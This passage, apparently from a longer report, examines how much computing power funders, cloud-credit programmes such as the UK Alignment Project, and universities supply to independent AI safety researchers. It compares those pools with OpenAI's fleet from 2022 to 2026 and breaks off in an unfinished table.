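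About 55 H100s could replace the 176 missing A100s, and renting them would cost $1.0 to $1.7 million a year at 2026 prices. This is a lot for a small charity, but a large foundation could easily afford it, as one philanthropy's spending on biology shows.

### A philanthropic cluster for biology

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) is the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his wife, Priscilla Chan. In September 2023, seven months after CAIS opened its cluster, CZI announced it would pay for more than 1,000 GPUs for nonprofit research in the life sciences. CZI's *Chan Zuckerberg Science To Build AI GPU Cluster To Model Cell Systems* argues that such clusters cost too much for many organisations, especially universities. Researchers would use the GPUs to build models that predict how healthy and diseased cells behave.

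The finished cluster has 1,024 H100s, which give it nearly thirteen times the computing power of the CAIS cluster at its full size and about forty times that of the 80 A100s. Renting that many H100s for a year would cost $18 to $31 million at 2026 prices.

CZI also shares its GPUs differently from CAIS. Its 2025 call for proposals, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AI Computing GPU RFA*, was for models too large to build with ordinary university resources. Applicants had to request at least 96 GPUs and could use them for up to a year. The smallest possible award therefore had more computing power than the CAIS cluster ever did. Winners received computing time but no money. CZI considered applications monthly from January to April 2025 and closed the call in May.

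A team with 96 H100s for a year can train a large model from scratch, but the biology cluster has room for only ten such teams at once. CAIS supported dozens of projects on a much smaller cluster. This suits safety research fairly well, because many safety experiments study or modify models that companies have already trained. Biologists who want a model of the cell often have to train it themselves, so the clusters differ in size partly because the two fields have different needs.

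CZI plans to expand. It has brought its scientific teams together in one organisation, Biohub. In *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology*, Biohub promises 10,000 GPUs by 2028. If all were H100s, Biohub would have nearly twice as much computing power as Isambard-AI. Newer chips could more than double Biohub's computing power again.

Zuckerberg explained the spending by saying that researchers "just want GPUs", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says researchers at his philanthropy don't want more lab space*. Chan added that GPUs cost much more than traditional laboratory space.

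CZI is unusual because few philanthropies have founders as rich as Zuckerberg or as familiar with AI hardware. Outside biologists also share the cluster's 1,024 GPUs with Biohub's own scientists. But CZI's spending shows that a philanthropy can pay for more than a thousand modern GPUs for a single field when its founders consider the work important enough. No donor is known to have built a cluster of that size for AI safety.

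## Cloud credits and grants for safety research

Most funders of AI safety research do not own chips. They give researchers money or credits, which the researchers use to rent computing time from a cloud company. This is much less work for the funder than running a cluster. Researchers do not have to queue behind other groups for GPUs, but they lose access to the chips when the grant ends.

The form of support determines what a researcher can do with it. Cash can pay for chips, salaries or travel. Cloud credits cover only the use of one company's chips, and API credits cover only queries to a developer's model through its API, the interface that programs use to reach it.

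### The Alignment Project

The main programme to combine grants with cloud credits is the Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute. It funds research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and on ways to control systems that do not. The UK government announced it on 30 July 2025, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, with over £15 million, grants of up to £1 million each, and up to £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Private investors could also buy stakes in companies working on alignment.

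Researchers in any country could apply through a university, nonprofit or company. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and chose 60, about one in thirteen of the original applications.

The fund had grown to £27 million by the time the institute announced the winners in February 2026. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the extra £12 million, and Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funds also joined. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million divided among 60 projects averages £450,000 each.

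The institute then planned to open a second round in the summer, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, the project's home page, the institute's *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. It gave no reason, but said the institute expected to offer other academic grants. There may therefore be no second round for researchers who missed the first, and no more credits for the 60 funded projects when theirs run out.

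### Whether the credits come on top of the fund

The £5 million in Amazon credits was probably an addition to the original £15 million. The clearest evidence comes from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that backs the project. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) describes the £15 million fund and then lists the credits among the things it will provide "in addition".

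The AI Security Institute's answers to applicants fit this reading. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives £15 million as the amount available to distribute to projects, and separately mentions "a substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers", without naming the others. One may be Anthropic, since Transformer's news report from the week of the launch, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, names both Amazon and Anthropic as suppliers of compute. That would also explain why the project's website later mentioned API credits.

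It is less clear what the £27 million includes. The institute describes the whole £12 million increase as funding, but some of the new partners' support could be cloud credits. Microsoft, for example, sells cloud computing, and neither the institute nor the government says how much Microsoft is contributing or in what form.

The institute does not appear to have published how much of the £5 million researchers have used, or how it divided the credits among projects. Much of it probably remains unused in 2026, because the institute announced the grants only in February and recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months. The amount was also "up to" £5 million, so Amazon may never have to supply all of it.

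Not every project receives credits. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes computing resources as optional, and some of the funded projects need very little compute. For example, a group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, which is mainly a problem in mathematical theory. A Stanford team, however, will need many GPU-hours because it plans to test a more predictable method of training models "at meaningful scale".

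### What the credits and grants can buy

The £5 million in credits is worth about $6.7 million at $1.35 to the pound. At $2.00 to $3.50 per H100-hour, the price range used here, the credits buy 1.9 to 3.4 million hours, enough to run 220 to 390 H100s for a year. This is more compute than the Center for AI Safety's cluster ever had, but OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply as much in one to two hours.

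The lower end of the range is probably more accurate. Researchers can spend credits only with the company that issued them, so they can't switch to a cheaper provider, and the company may value its gift at list prices. If Amazon charged $4.50 an hour for an H100, as Nebius did in October 2026, the credits would buy 1.5 million hours, enough to run about 170 H100s for a year.

An equal split among the 60 projects would give each 32,000 to 56,000 H100-hours, or three to six times the largest Gateway award on Isambard-AI. If only 20 projects wanted credits, each could have about 100,000 to 170,000 hours. That would keep 11 to 19 H100s running for a year, enough to fine-tune many models or study a large one in detail, but far too little to train a frontier model.

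Researchers can also pay for compute from their grants. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lists cloud computing as an eligible cost. It also allows equipment purchases, but projects must deduct the value the equipment will still have when the project ends. They cannot claim for hardware meant for long-term use, so a university could not use the grant to build a lasting cluster.

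Credits have a practical advantage over cash because projects don't have to pay for compute before their grant money arrives. The institute normally pays grants monthly in arrears, once a project has reported its progress, so a small nonprofit that rents $50,000 of GPUs in a month may have to pay the bill itself and wait for the money.

A maximum grant of £1 million would rent 44 to 77 H100s for a year if the project spent nothing on staff. Salaries usually take much of a research grant, but the institute has not published a breakdown, so the share spent on compute has to be assumed. If the 60 projects spent a tenth of the £27 million on compute and used all of Amazon's credits, they could run 340 to 590 H100s for a year. If they spent half, they could run 810 to 1,430.

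### Other grants and fellowships

The institute also runs smaller programmes. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on safety and security problems such as cyberattacks and AI misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* says the institute may provide compute to these projects case by case. The largest grant would cover the rent of 9 to 15 H100s for a year, again with nothing left for salaries. Another programme supports 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures in places such as hospitals and financial markets. Many of these projects probably need less compute than experiments on the models themselves.

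In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees of how AI systems will behave. This is more than twice the Alignment Project's fund, but it covers research as a whole, and it is unclear how much will go to compute.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of this kind of research. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Transformer has a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy is its main funder, and the total depends on which grants it counted as technical. By that estimate, the Alignment Project's first £15 million (about $20 million) was more than Open Philanthropy gave to such projects that year.

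Schmidt Sciences supports safety research with its own grants and through the Alignment Project. In September 2025, its grantees could still apply to use the Center for AI Safety's cluster. Schmidt Sciences' share of the Alignment Project's money is not public, and most other backers' shares don't seem to be either. One exception is CIFAR, which promised up to $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, for Canadian projects.

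The developers also support individual researchers. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* reports that Anthropic's four-month fellowship for early-career safety researchers pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for compute. At 2026 prices, $15,000 would run six to ten H100s for the month. That is generous for one person and nearly equals the fellow's pay of about $16,700 a month. If other safety researchers needed as much, a grant with only a tenth of its money set aside for compute would not cover their needs.

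These fellows' work is a borderline case of external safety research, because Anthropic's researchers supervise them and Granted AI reports that more than 40% of the first group went on to work at Anthropic full-time. The programme gives new researchers compute they would struggle to get elsewhere, but it also helps Anthropic recruit.

### An upper bound

No complete yearly total for safety philanthropy is available. Adding the large known amounts and assuming that all the money went on renting H100s gives a rough ceiling on the compute funders could supply.

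| Source of money | Amount | Date | H100-years if all of it paid for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical alignment and oversight | $12 million | Grants made in 2024 | 390–680 |
| Alignment Project, fund | £27 million ($36 million) | Total in February 2026 | 1,190–2,080 |
| Alignment Project, Amazon credits | Up to £5 million ($6.7 million) | Announced July 2025 | 220–390 |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million ($80 million) | Announced 2024 | 2,600–4,550 |
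| Total | About $135 million | | 4,400–7,700 |

The philanthropic grants in the first row are the only funding that definitely covers a single year. They would have been enough to rent 390 to 680 H100s at 2026 prices, and somewhat more at the lower prices of 2024. The rest is mostly public and corporate money that funders will spend over longer periods, so the total is much larger than the amount available in any one year.

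The table may also count some money twice. ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's backers and could be paying its share from the Safeguarded AI budget. If the £27 million includes any of Amazon's credits, the table counts those twice too. Adding Schmidt Sciences' grants would cause more double counting, because part of its money is already in the Alignment Project.

The table omits several sources, including Schmidt Sciences' separate grants, Coefficient Giving's grants since 2024 and the free credits that developers give directly to researchers. In its guide, Granted AI advertises a "map" to $200 million in safety grants, which would buy 6,500 to 11,400 H100-years. The $200 million may be too high, because Granted AI sells grant-writing software and benefits from advertising a large total, and because the sum may include programmes that run for several years.

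The total in the table is less than 9,000 H100e, which was 1% of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025, even on the assumption that funders pay no salaries and spend several years' money in one year. Using the $200 million instead gives a range with 9,000 near the middle. Even if the table missed half of the money, these funders together could rent at most about 2% as much compute as OpenAI had for R&D.

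DIGIT, a technology news site, called the Alignment Project's £27 million "a rounding error" beside spending on AI development. The comparison is fair for compute but less so for research as a whole. The average grant of £450,000 can pay several researchers for a year, and some useful work, such as proving mathematical results about AI systems, may need no GPUs.

### Support from companies with a stake in the results

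Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all back the Alignment Project, and all develop or sell the kind of AI systems the researchers study. A company could use its money to favour research that makes its products look safe, or to discourage research that might lead to costly regulation. It could do this without openly rejecting anyone, because researchers who expect to need more credits next year might avoid topics that would embarrass the company supplying them.

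The project's rules leave funders some room for influence. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria. The institute's *How to apply* states that funders may also set their own conditions for the grants they pay for. The institute told applicants that it would settle any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project. None of this shows that a company has blocked a project or a paper, but outsiders cannot tell how each company scored the applications or whether the scores changed any decisions.

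OpenAI says that its $7.5 million grant does not influence how the project selects research, and only lets it fund more of the proposals that reviewers have already approved. The timing supports this, since the institute had planned to make its decisions in November 2025 and OpenAI's contribution became public three months later, with the list of winners. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant.

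This answers the objection fairly well for the first round, but not for later ones. OpenAI can decide whether to contribute again after seeing what the first 60 projects publish. Companies can also stop giving for reasons unrelated to the results, as several did when they paused their donations to NAIRR.

The institute requires assessors to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and the researchers who help shortlisted applicants do not sit on the final panel. But the field is small, and its members have many connections. Zico Kolter, who advises the project on research priorities, is on OpenAI's board. Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the grants. Some conflicts of interest would therefore remain even without company money.

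Researchers' dependence on the provider is a bigger problem with API credits than with cloud credits. A researcher with Amazon's cloud credits can download an open-weight model, examine its internal calculations, retrain it and keep a copy for others to check. Amazon does not need to know what the experiment is about. With API credits, the researcher can normally see only the model's answers. The developer decides which models are available, can withdraw or change them before anyone repeats the experiment, and can see the queries. It can also close an account that breaks its rules, which is a risk for researchers who test whether a model will help with something dangerous.

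API credits are also hard to compare with the other amounts in this section. Developers charge by the amount of text and do not publish how much chip time each query takes, so $1,000 of credits cannot reliably be converted into GPU-hours.

The main argument for API credits is that they let outsiders test the most capable models, which can't be downloaded and run on rented hardware. A researcher who wants to know whether a new version of ChatGPT deceives its users has to query OpenAI's model, and free queries let them run thousands of trials. API credits also work well alongside GPUs, and Geodesic Research used both for its work on Isambard-AI.

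OpenAI argues that frontier developers are in a unique position to do alignment work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent teams can explore theories and approaches that do not fit a company's plans. This describes each side's present advantages reasonably well, and the Alignment Project's mixture of mathematics, economics and cognitive science fits it. But the division partly results from who has the chips. If outsiders do only the work that needs little compute, nobody independent will be able to repeat the developers' largest safety experiments.

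A shared fund with its own reviewers can reduce any single cash donor's influence. Cloud credits are also fairly easy to replace, because many companies rent out GPUs. But only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models, so researchers who study them will depend on the company no matter who pays for the compute.

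## GPUs available to university researchers

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs at once, for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. National totals and grant budgets do not show how many GPUs one researcher can use.

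Four A100s provide about as much compute as 1.3 H100s. Running them for a week takes 672 A100-hours, equivalent to about 210 H100-hours, which would cost $420 to $740 to rent at 2026 prices.

Four GPUs can also provide much less compute than this. Besides the A100, the most common models in the survey included the RTX 3090, a desktop card that cost $1,300 in 2024, when an A100 cost $19,000. Four RTX 3090s together are slower at 16-bit arithmetic than one A100, and each has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the A100's 80. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s.

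Between 70% and 80% of respondents used their GPUs for jobs such as fine-tuning (training an existing model further), running finished models and training small ones, and 57% analysed how models work, which is common in safety research. Only 17% had pre-trained a language or vision model (trained it from scratch on a large dataset), and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

### Satisfaction and adaptation

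Almost all respondents depended on machines their institution owned, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Cost is a likely reason. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price excludes electricity and maintenance labour, so the real difference is smaller.

Two-thirds of respondents rated their access to GPUs at 3 or below on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. One respondent said waits for GPUs could reach two or three days, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. For 41%, the institution's cluster could not run one job across several servers, which limits the size of model they can work with.

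The survey had only 50 respondents, from 35 institutions in several countries, and about 60% were doctoral students. Khandelwal and colleagues found them through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so the sample was not random. Even a random sample of that size would give the 85% figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. People unhappy with their GPUs may have been more likely to answer, which would make access look worse than it is. But researchers in these networks may also have been at better-equipped universities than average.

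*Resource Democratization*, a 2024 CSET paper by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, reports a larger survey that found less concern about compute. The more than 500 AI researchers surveyed worried more about talent and data. Academics and company researchers gave similar answers on most points.

The two results are compatible if researchers choose projects that suit their equipment. In an interview with AIhub, a website about AI research, the CSET team suggested that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields that need less of it. They added that more compute could still help future researchers and make new problems solvable.

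The *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024), based on a meeting of AI and computing specialists, similarly describes academics as resigned to whatever work their resources allow. A safety researcher who has spent years studying small models may therefore report no shortage of GPUs, even if larger models have different problems that nobody outside the companies can study.

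### How long it takes to train a model

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to train well-known models on academic hardware. For each set of GPUs, they timed only a few training steps on random data and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training. They kept the original training settings, because changing them could produce a different model.

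They also tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, such as dividing a model among several GPUs or discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. These methods usually slow training, but they can speed it up if the GPU uses the freed memory to process more data at once.

The table gives their best estimates for Pythia, a family of open-weight language models made for research on how models learn. All the models in the table fit on four GPUs.

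| Model (parameters) | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Four H100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 31 days | 15 days |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 69 days | 32 days |

A researcher with four A100s for a few days could train only the smallest of these models. Several weeks on the same GPUs might be enough to train the 1-billion-parameter model, which its developers trained on 64 GPUs in three days. The largest model would take almost five years to train on four RTX 3090s.

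The 18-day estimate is probably too optimistic. By the paper's figures, training the 1-billion-parameter model takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take four A100s 17.7 days at full rated speed. Finishing in 18 days would therefore require almost perfect utilisation. At 40% utilisation, training would take about 44 days, close to the 41 days that Khandelwal and colleagues estimated with ordinary settings. They acknowledge that real training may have further overheads.

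In their tests, the best combination of memory-saving methods was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median one, so a student who lacked the expertise to choose and picked a combination at random could easily waste more than half of the GPU time.

Pythia is also small by later standards, in both size and training data. OLMo-1B, another open model with about a billion parameters, was trained on ten times as much text. Even by the optimistic method, training OLMo-1B on four A100s would take roughly 180 days.

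Researchers with more money can train models faster. A machine with four H100s cost about $130,000 in 2024 and could train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in an estimated eight days. A desktop computer with two RTX 3090s cost about $4,000 and would take 108 days. The cheaper machine might be enough for one training run, but many experiments compare several versions of a model, and few doctoral students can wait 108 days for each.

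### GPUs in published papers

Published papers provide a second way to measure the compute researchers use. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for terms such as "large language model" found 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks.

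Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the same number available to the typical respondent in the Brown survey. The mean was 46, because a few papers used far more.

The real distribution may be even more lopsided. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers vary, was 933. If about 1,000 papers reported a number of GPUs, a single paper reporting roughly 30,000, or a single data error of that size, could produce a standard deviation that large and would add about 30 to the mean. The median is therefore a much better guide to ordinary research.

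Hao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract the number of GPUs from papers, so errors are likely. Only 16.5% of papers had a usable number. In a sample of 312 papers, human readers found the number in 172, but the model found it in only 116.

Papers also tend to understate how many GPUs their authors used. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 lead authors and could compare the answers with the published paper in 140 cases. In 46% of these, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and in 15%, fewer. Authors explained that they had left some experiments out of the final paper. A GPU count doesn't show how long the GPUs were used, so four GPUs used for a day count the same as four used for six months.

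About a fifth of the papers came from companies. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU numbers between companies and universities, but the papers may understate companies' resources if companies publish their smaller studies and keep their largest experiments private, or omit the number of GPUs from papers about their main models.

The type of research made a clearer difference. Papers on pre-training used significantly more GPUs than those on fine-tuning or on running finished models, but only 13% of papers were mainly about pre-training.

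Papers that used more GPUs had slightly more citations, and the association was stronger for total computing speed. This does not show that more compute makes research more influential. A famous laboratory can attract both GPUs and readers, so its papers might have many citations even if it had fewer GPUs. Researchers with successful papers also find it easier to win grants, which can pay for more compute. And a team that trains a large model may release it, and its users then cite the paper.

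Hao and colleagues acknowledge that reputation, institutional resources and professional networks probably affect the association. They also found highly cited papers from institutions with little compute. Rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar, and the rejected papers all came from one conference.

A better test would compare researchers who received GPUs by chance with similar researchers who did not. Britain's Gateway route could allow this because its selection is partly random.

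### Campus clusters

Universities' own machines vary enormously. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. A Swiss respondent said that the country's universities would soon have GPUs to share. These turned out to be 10,000 H100s, nearly twice the number of GPUs in Isambard-AI.

Most research universities are somewhere in between. According to Gil and Jha, a shared campus cluster typically has a few hundred data-centre GPUs. Many research groups also buy their own smaller machines with grant money, so that students are sure to have GPUs before a deadline. The students often have to maintain the machines, which takes time from research and teaches them little of use.

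Even at a rich university, a single team may get few GPUs. Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster* describes a cluster of 40 H100s that opened in autumn 2024 to researchers affiliated with HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Each person can normally use eight GPUs at once and each team sixteen, for up to three days per job. The main queue has 32 GPUs, so two teams at their limits would fill it. Users can exceed these limits in a low-priority queue, where other people's jobs may interrupt theirs.

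Other groups at Stanford have their own clusters in addition to these 40 H100s. The H100s alone have about half the computing power that the Center for AI Safety's cluster had at its full size, and more than the 80 A100s that remained in it in 2026.

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Texas A&M University was spending $45 million on a planned system with 760 Hopper GPUs. That would be 19 times as many GPUs as in the HAI cluster, but less than 0.05 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

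Some academics get more compute by working part-time for a company or sending students there as interns. Gil and Jha say this can give them access to clusters with hundreds or tens of thousands of GPUs, but companies do not always let them publish the results. This is a serious drawback for safety research, because others need to see evidence of a flaw in a company's model.

### Concentration at the leading universities

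People at large research universities do most of the computing on national machines, though in principle these machines help researchers whose own universities have few GPUs. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) analysed records from NSF's ACCESS programme and its predecessor. Between 2014 and 2023, universities in the top US research category, known as R1, had 71% of the users and accounted for 77% of the computing.

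*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites these figures as evidence that access remains uneven. It analysed spending at 146 R1 universities, while ACCESS had served 2,082 institutions by June 2026. A small minority of institutions therefore does about three-quarters of the work.

The main reason seems to be that most users are at R1 universities. The average user there consumed only about 40% more than the average user elsewhere. Spreading computing time more widely would therefore require bringing in new users from smaller institutions, not just giving existing users larger awards. This may be difficult. Gil and Jha report that many AI researchers don't know about the national machines or don't think they are worth learning to use.

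Computing time is even more concentrated among individuals. Between September 2022 and December 2023, about 10% of users consumed about 90% of the time. Some of these users were shared accounts that served thousands of people through scientific websites, but removing those accounts did not change the overall pattern. The top 10% of project leaders accounted for just under 80% of the time.

These figures may not describe AI research well, because they cover every science and GPUs were a small though fast-growing part of the total. AI-related activity on ACCESS increased by 900% between September 2022 and June 2026, so most of it is probably too recent to appear in the figures for 2014 to 2023.

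Universities' ability to buy their own GPUs is also becoming less equal. Allen and Taufer report that, in the latest year of a survey of American computing departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and its success rate fell from 26% to 19%. Research groups often buy GPUs with grant money, so fewer will probably be able to buy them.

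### The lack of data on safety researchers

No published survey appears to cover the compute of AI safety researchers alone, or of independent researchers and nonprofit laboratories in the field. The closest is an online form in the post *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, meant to find out whether there was enough demand for an organisation to run a shared cluster for academic safety groups and independent researchers. No results seem to be public.

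According to the post, these researchers spent a lot of time maintaining small numbers of servers, university groups had to deal with slow purchasing and hiring rules, and independent researchers might have no large-memory GPUs at all. In the comments, one reader pointed out that Google gave away time on its TPUs through a research programme, but users still had to pay for storage and other cloud services. The reader said that these costs were under $500 a month, but many people could not afford them, even to get chip time worth more than $50,000 a month.

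The studies of AI researchers in general don't report separately on the GPUs available to safety researchers. Khandelwal and colleagues did not ask whether respondents worked on safety. Hao and colleagues had categories for security, which included resistance to adversarial attacks, and for explaining how models work, but neither matches safety research closely. The security papers had a lower median number of GPUs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

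The Center for AI Safety's 2023 survey covered only researchers who already used its cluster, so it left out people who had given up on an experiment for lack of compute or had never applied for access.

Four GPUs is a reasonable guess for a safety researcher at a university, because safety researchers usually share machines with their colleagues in machine learning. The figure is unreliable outside universities, where an independent researcher may have only a desktop GPU, while a nonprofit with a large grant can rent dozens of H100s for a month.

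## How the gap has changed since 2022

In spring 2022 the largest public machine for AI was about as powerful as the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. Epoch AI's table of GPU clusters lists the GPT-4 cluster at 25,000 A100s, or 7,900 H100 equivalents, in April. A month later the US Department of Energy opened Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 37,632 of AMD's MI250X chips, or 7,300 H100 equivalents.

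The Frontier supercomputer was arguably more powerful than the GPT-4 cluster, because H100e undervalues Frontier's MI250X chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) rates Frontier as equivalent to 14,566 H100s in 16-bit speed, almost twice the GPT-4 cluster. Epoch AI itself says H100e gives only a "sense" of a machine's size and is less meaningful for machines built before about 2021.

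The hardware was similar, but OpenAI used its cluster to train a single model for about three months, while researchers in many fields shared Frontier. OpenAI may also have had other chips in 2022. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's total computing capacity start at the end of 2023, with the equivalent of 103,000 H100s.

### The pools side by side

The table gives each pool in H100e at the end of the year, unless a month is shown. "None" means the pool did not exist yet, and an empty cell means no reliable figure is available.

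| Pool | Kind of compute | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In use | 7,900 (April, GPT-4 cluster only) | 103,000 | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | |
| Five frontier developers | In use | | | 1,464,000 | 6,127,000 | |
| Largest known public machine | Installed | 7,300 (May) | 7,300 (June) | | 44,000 (May) | |
| NAIRR's public machines | Installed | None | None | 2,000 (April) | | 1,700 (January) |
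| NAIRR's grants of time to AI projects | Allocated | None | None | 100 (mid-year) | | |
| UK AI Research Resource | Installed | None | | 1,030 | 6,300 | 6,900 (October) |
| AI Security Institute's share of the UK resource | Earmarked | None | | | | |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | Earmarked | None | 81 | 81 | 81 | 25 (May) |
| Amazon's credits for the Alignment Project | Earmarked | None | None | None | | 220–390 (if spent in one year) |

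Adding the rows would count some chips twice. For example, the AI Security Institute's share is part of the UK total, and NAIRR's grants are for time on its public machines. The figure of 100 for those grants is CSET's count of the computation allocated by mid-2024, spread over a year and converted at 16-bit speed.

*GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, as the largest known public machine in May 2025. Pilz and colleagues put its performance at 22% of that of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs, or about 44,000 H100e.

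### OpenAI's fleet against each pool

OpenAI had about 1,300 times as much compute as the Center for AI Safety's cluster at the end of 2023, 4,800 times as much a year later, and 21,600 times as much at the end of 2025. The cluster probably stayed the same size, so the whole increase came from OpenAI's growth. If the Center for AI Safety had already cut the cluster to 80 GPUs by December 2025, the ratio for that date would be about 69,000.

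The ratio will almost certainly be higher at the end of 2026. If OpenAI reaches five million H100e by December, as Epoch AI's forecast implies, it will have about 200,000 times the 25 H100e that remained in the cluster in May.

The gap narrowed for Britain's public machines, at least for a year. OpenAI had about 370 times as much compute as the whole AI Research Resource at the end of 2024 and about 280 times as much at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI opened in full during 2025, and the British total grew sixfold while OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold. Isambard-AI alone had about 1/320 of the compute of OpenAI's fleet, and about 1/1,100 of the five developers' combined 6.1 million H100e.

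Britain is unlikely to keep this gain. By October 2026, Zenith had raised the UK total by only about a tenth. If OpenAI has five million H100e in December, it would have more than 700 times as much compute as the AI Research Resource.

In the United States, the gap widened instead. In April 2024, NAIRR's public machines had about 2,000 H100e. OpenAI had between 103,000, its total at the end of 2023, and 384,000, its total at the end of 2024, or 50 to 190 times as much. By January 2026 the ratio was about 1,000. Most of the increase came from OpenAI's growth, but the closure of Summit also removed most of NAIRR's older capacity.

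Installed capacity flatters NAIRR, because most of the machines' time went to other users. CSET counted about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP allocated to AI projects by mid-2024. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do:

1,743,000 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

At that speed, the fleet would do all the allocated computation in about 31 minutes. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023 would have needed almost nine hours. The comparison assumes peak speed on both sides, so it holds as long as utilisation is similar. Including the 750,000 hours that CSET left out would raise the 31 minutes to about 40.

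### Growth in industry and the public sector

Each of these ratios depends on a few machines, so one opening or closure can change it a great deal. Pilz and colleagues studied the two sectors more broadly, using web searches, company announcements and the Top500 list to collect data on about 500 AI supercomputers that opened between 2019 and early 2025. They included only machines that opened with at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful one at the time.

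Companies' share of the computing power in this dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, with the rest in mixed ownership. The computing power of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year (90% interval 2.5 to 2.9), and that of the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold (1.6 to 2.2). If both sectors had grown at the same rate, a difference this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time.

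Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to the commercial value of AI, which attracted private investment that public budgets did not match. They estimate that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion, while Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each. Governments also tend to build a few machines for research, whereas a large technology company may build dozens, partly to serve its users.

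The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage is uneven. It includes about half of Meta's computing power, for example, but none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably above 80%.

The shares also reflect who owns the chips, and a university can rent chips from a company. But Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand can be too expensive for academics, even for a short time.

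Chip sales suggest that companies' compute has grown faster than the dataset implies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's sales data, estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This estimate also has weaknesses, since the data for some chipmakers begins only in 2024. But companies own most of the chips, so total growth of 3.3-fold a year would be hard to reconcile with the dataset's figure of only 2.7-fold for companies.

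If two pools grow at steady rates, the time in which the ratio between them doubles is:

Doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln (faster yearly growth ÷ slower yearly growth)

The table applies this to several pairs. The 1.8-fold annual growth rate for all public clusters comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the same dataset.

| Pools compared | Yearly growth | Ratio doubles about every |
|---|---|---|
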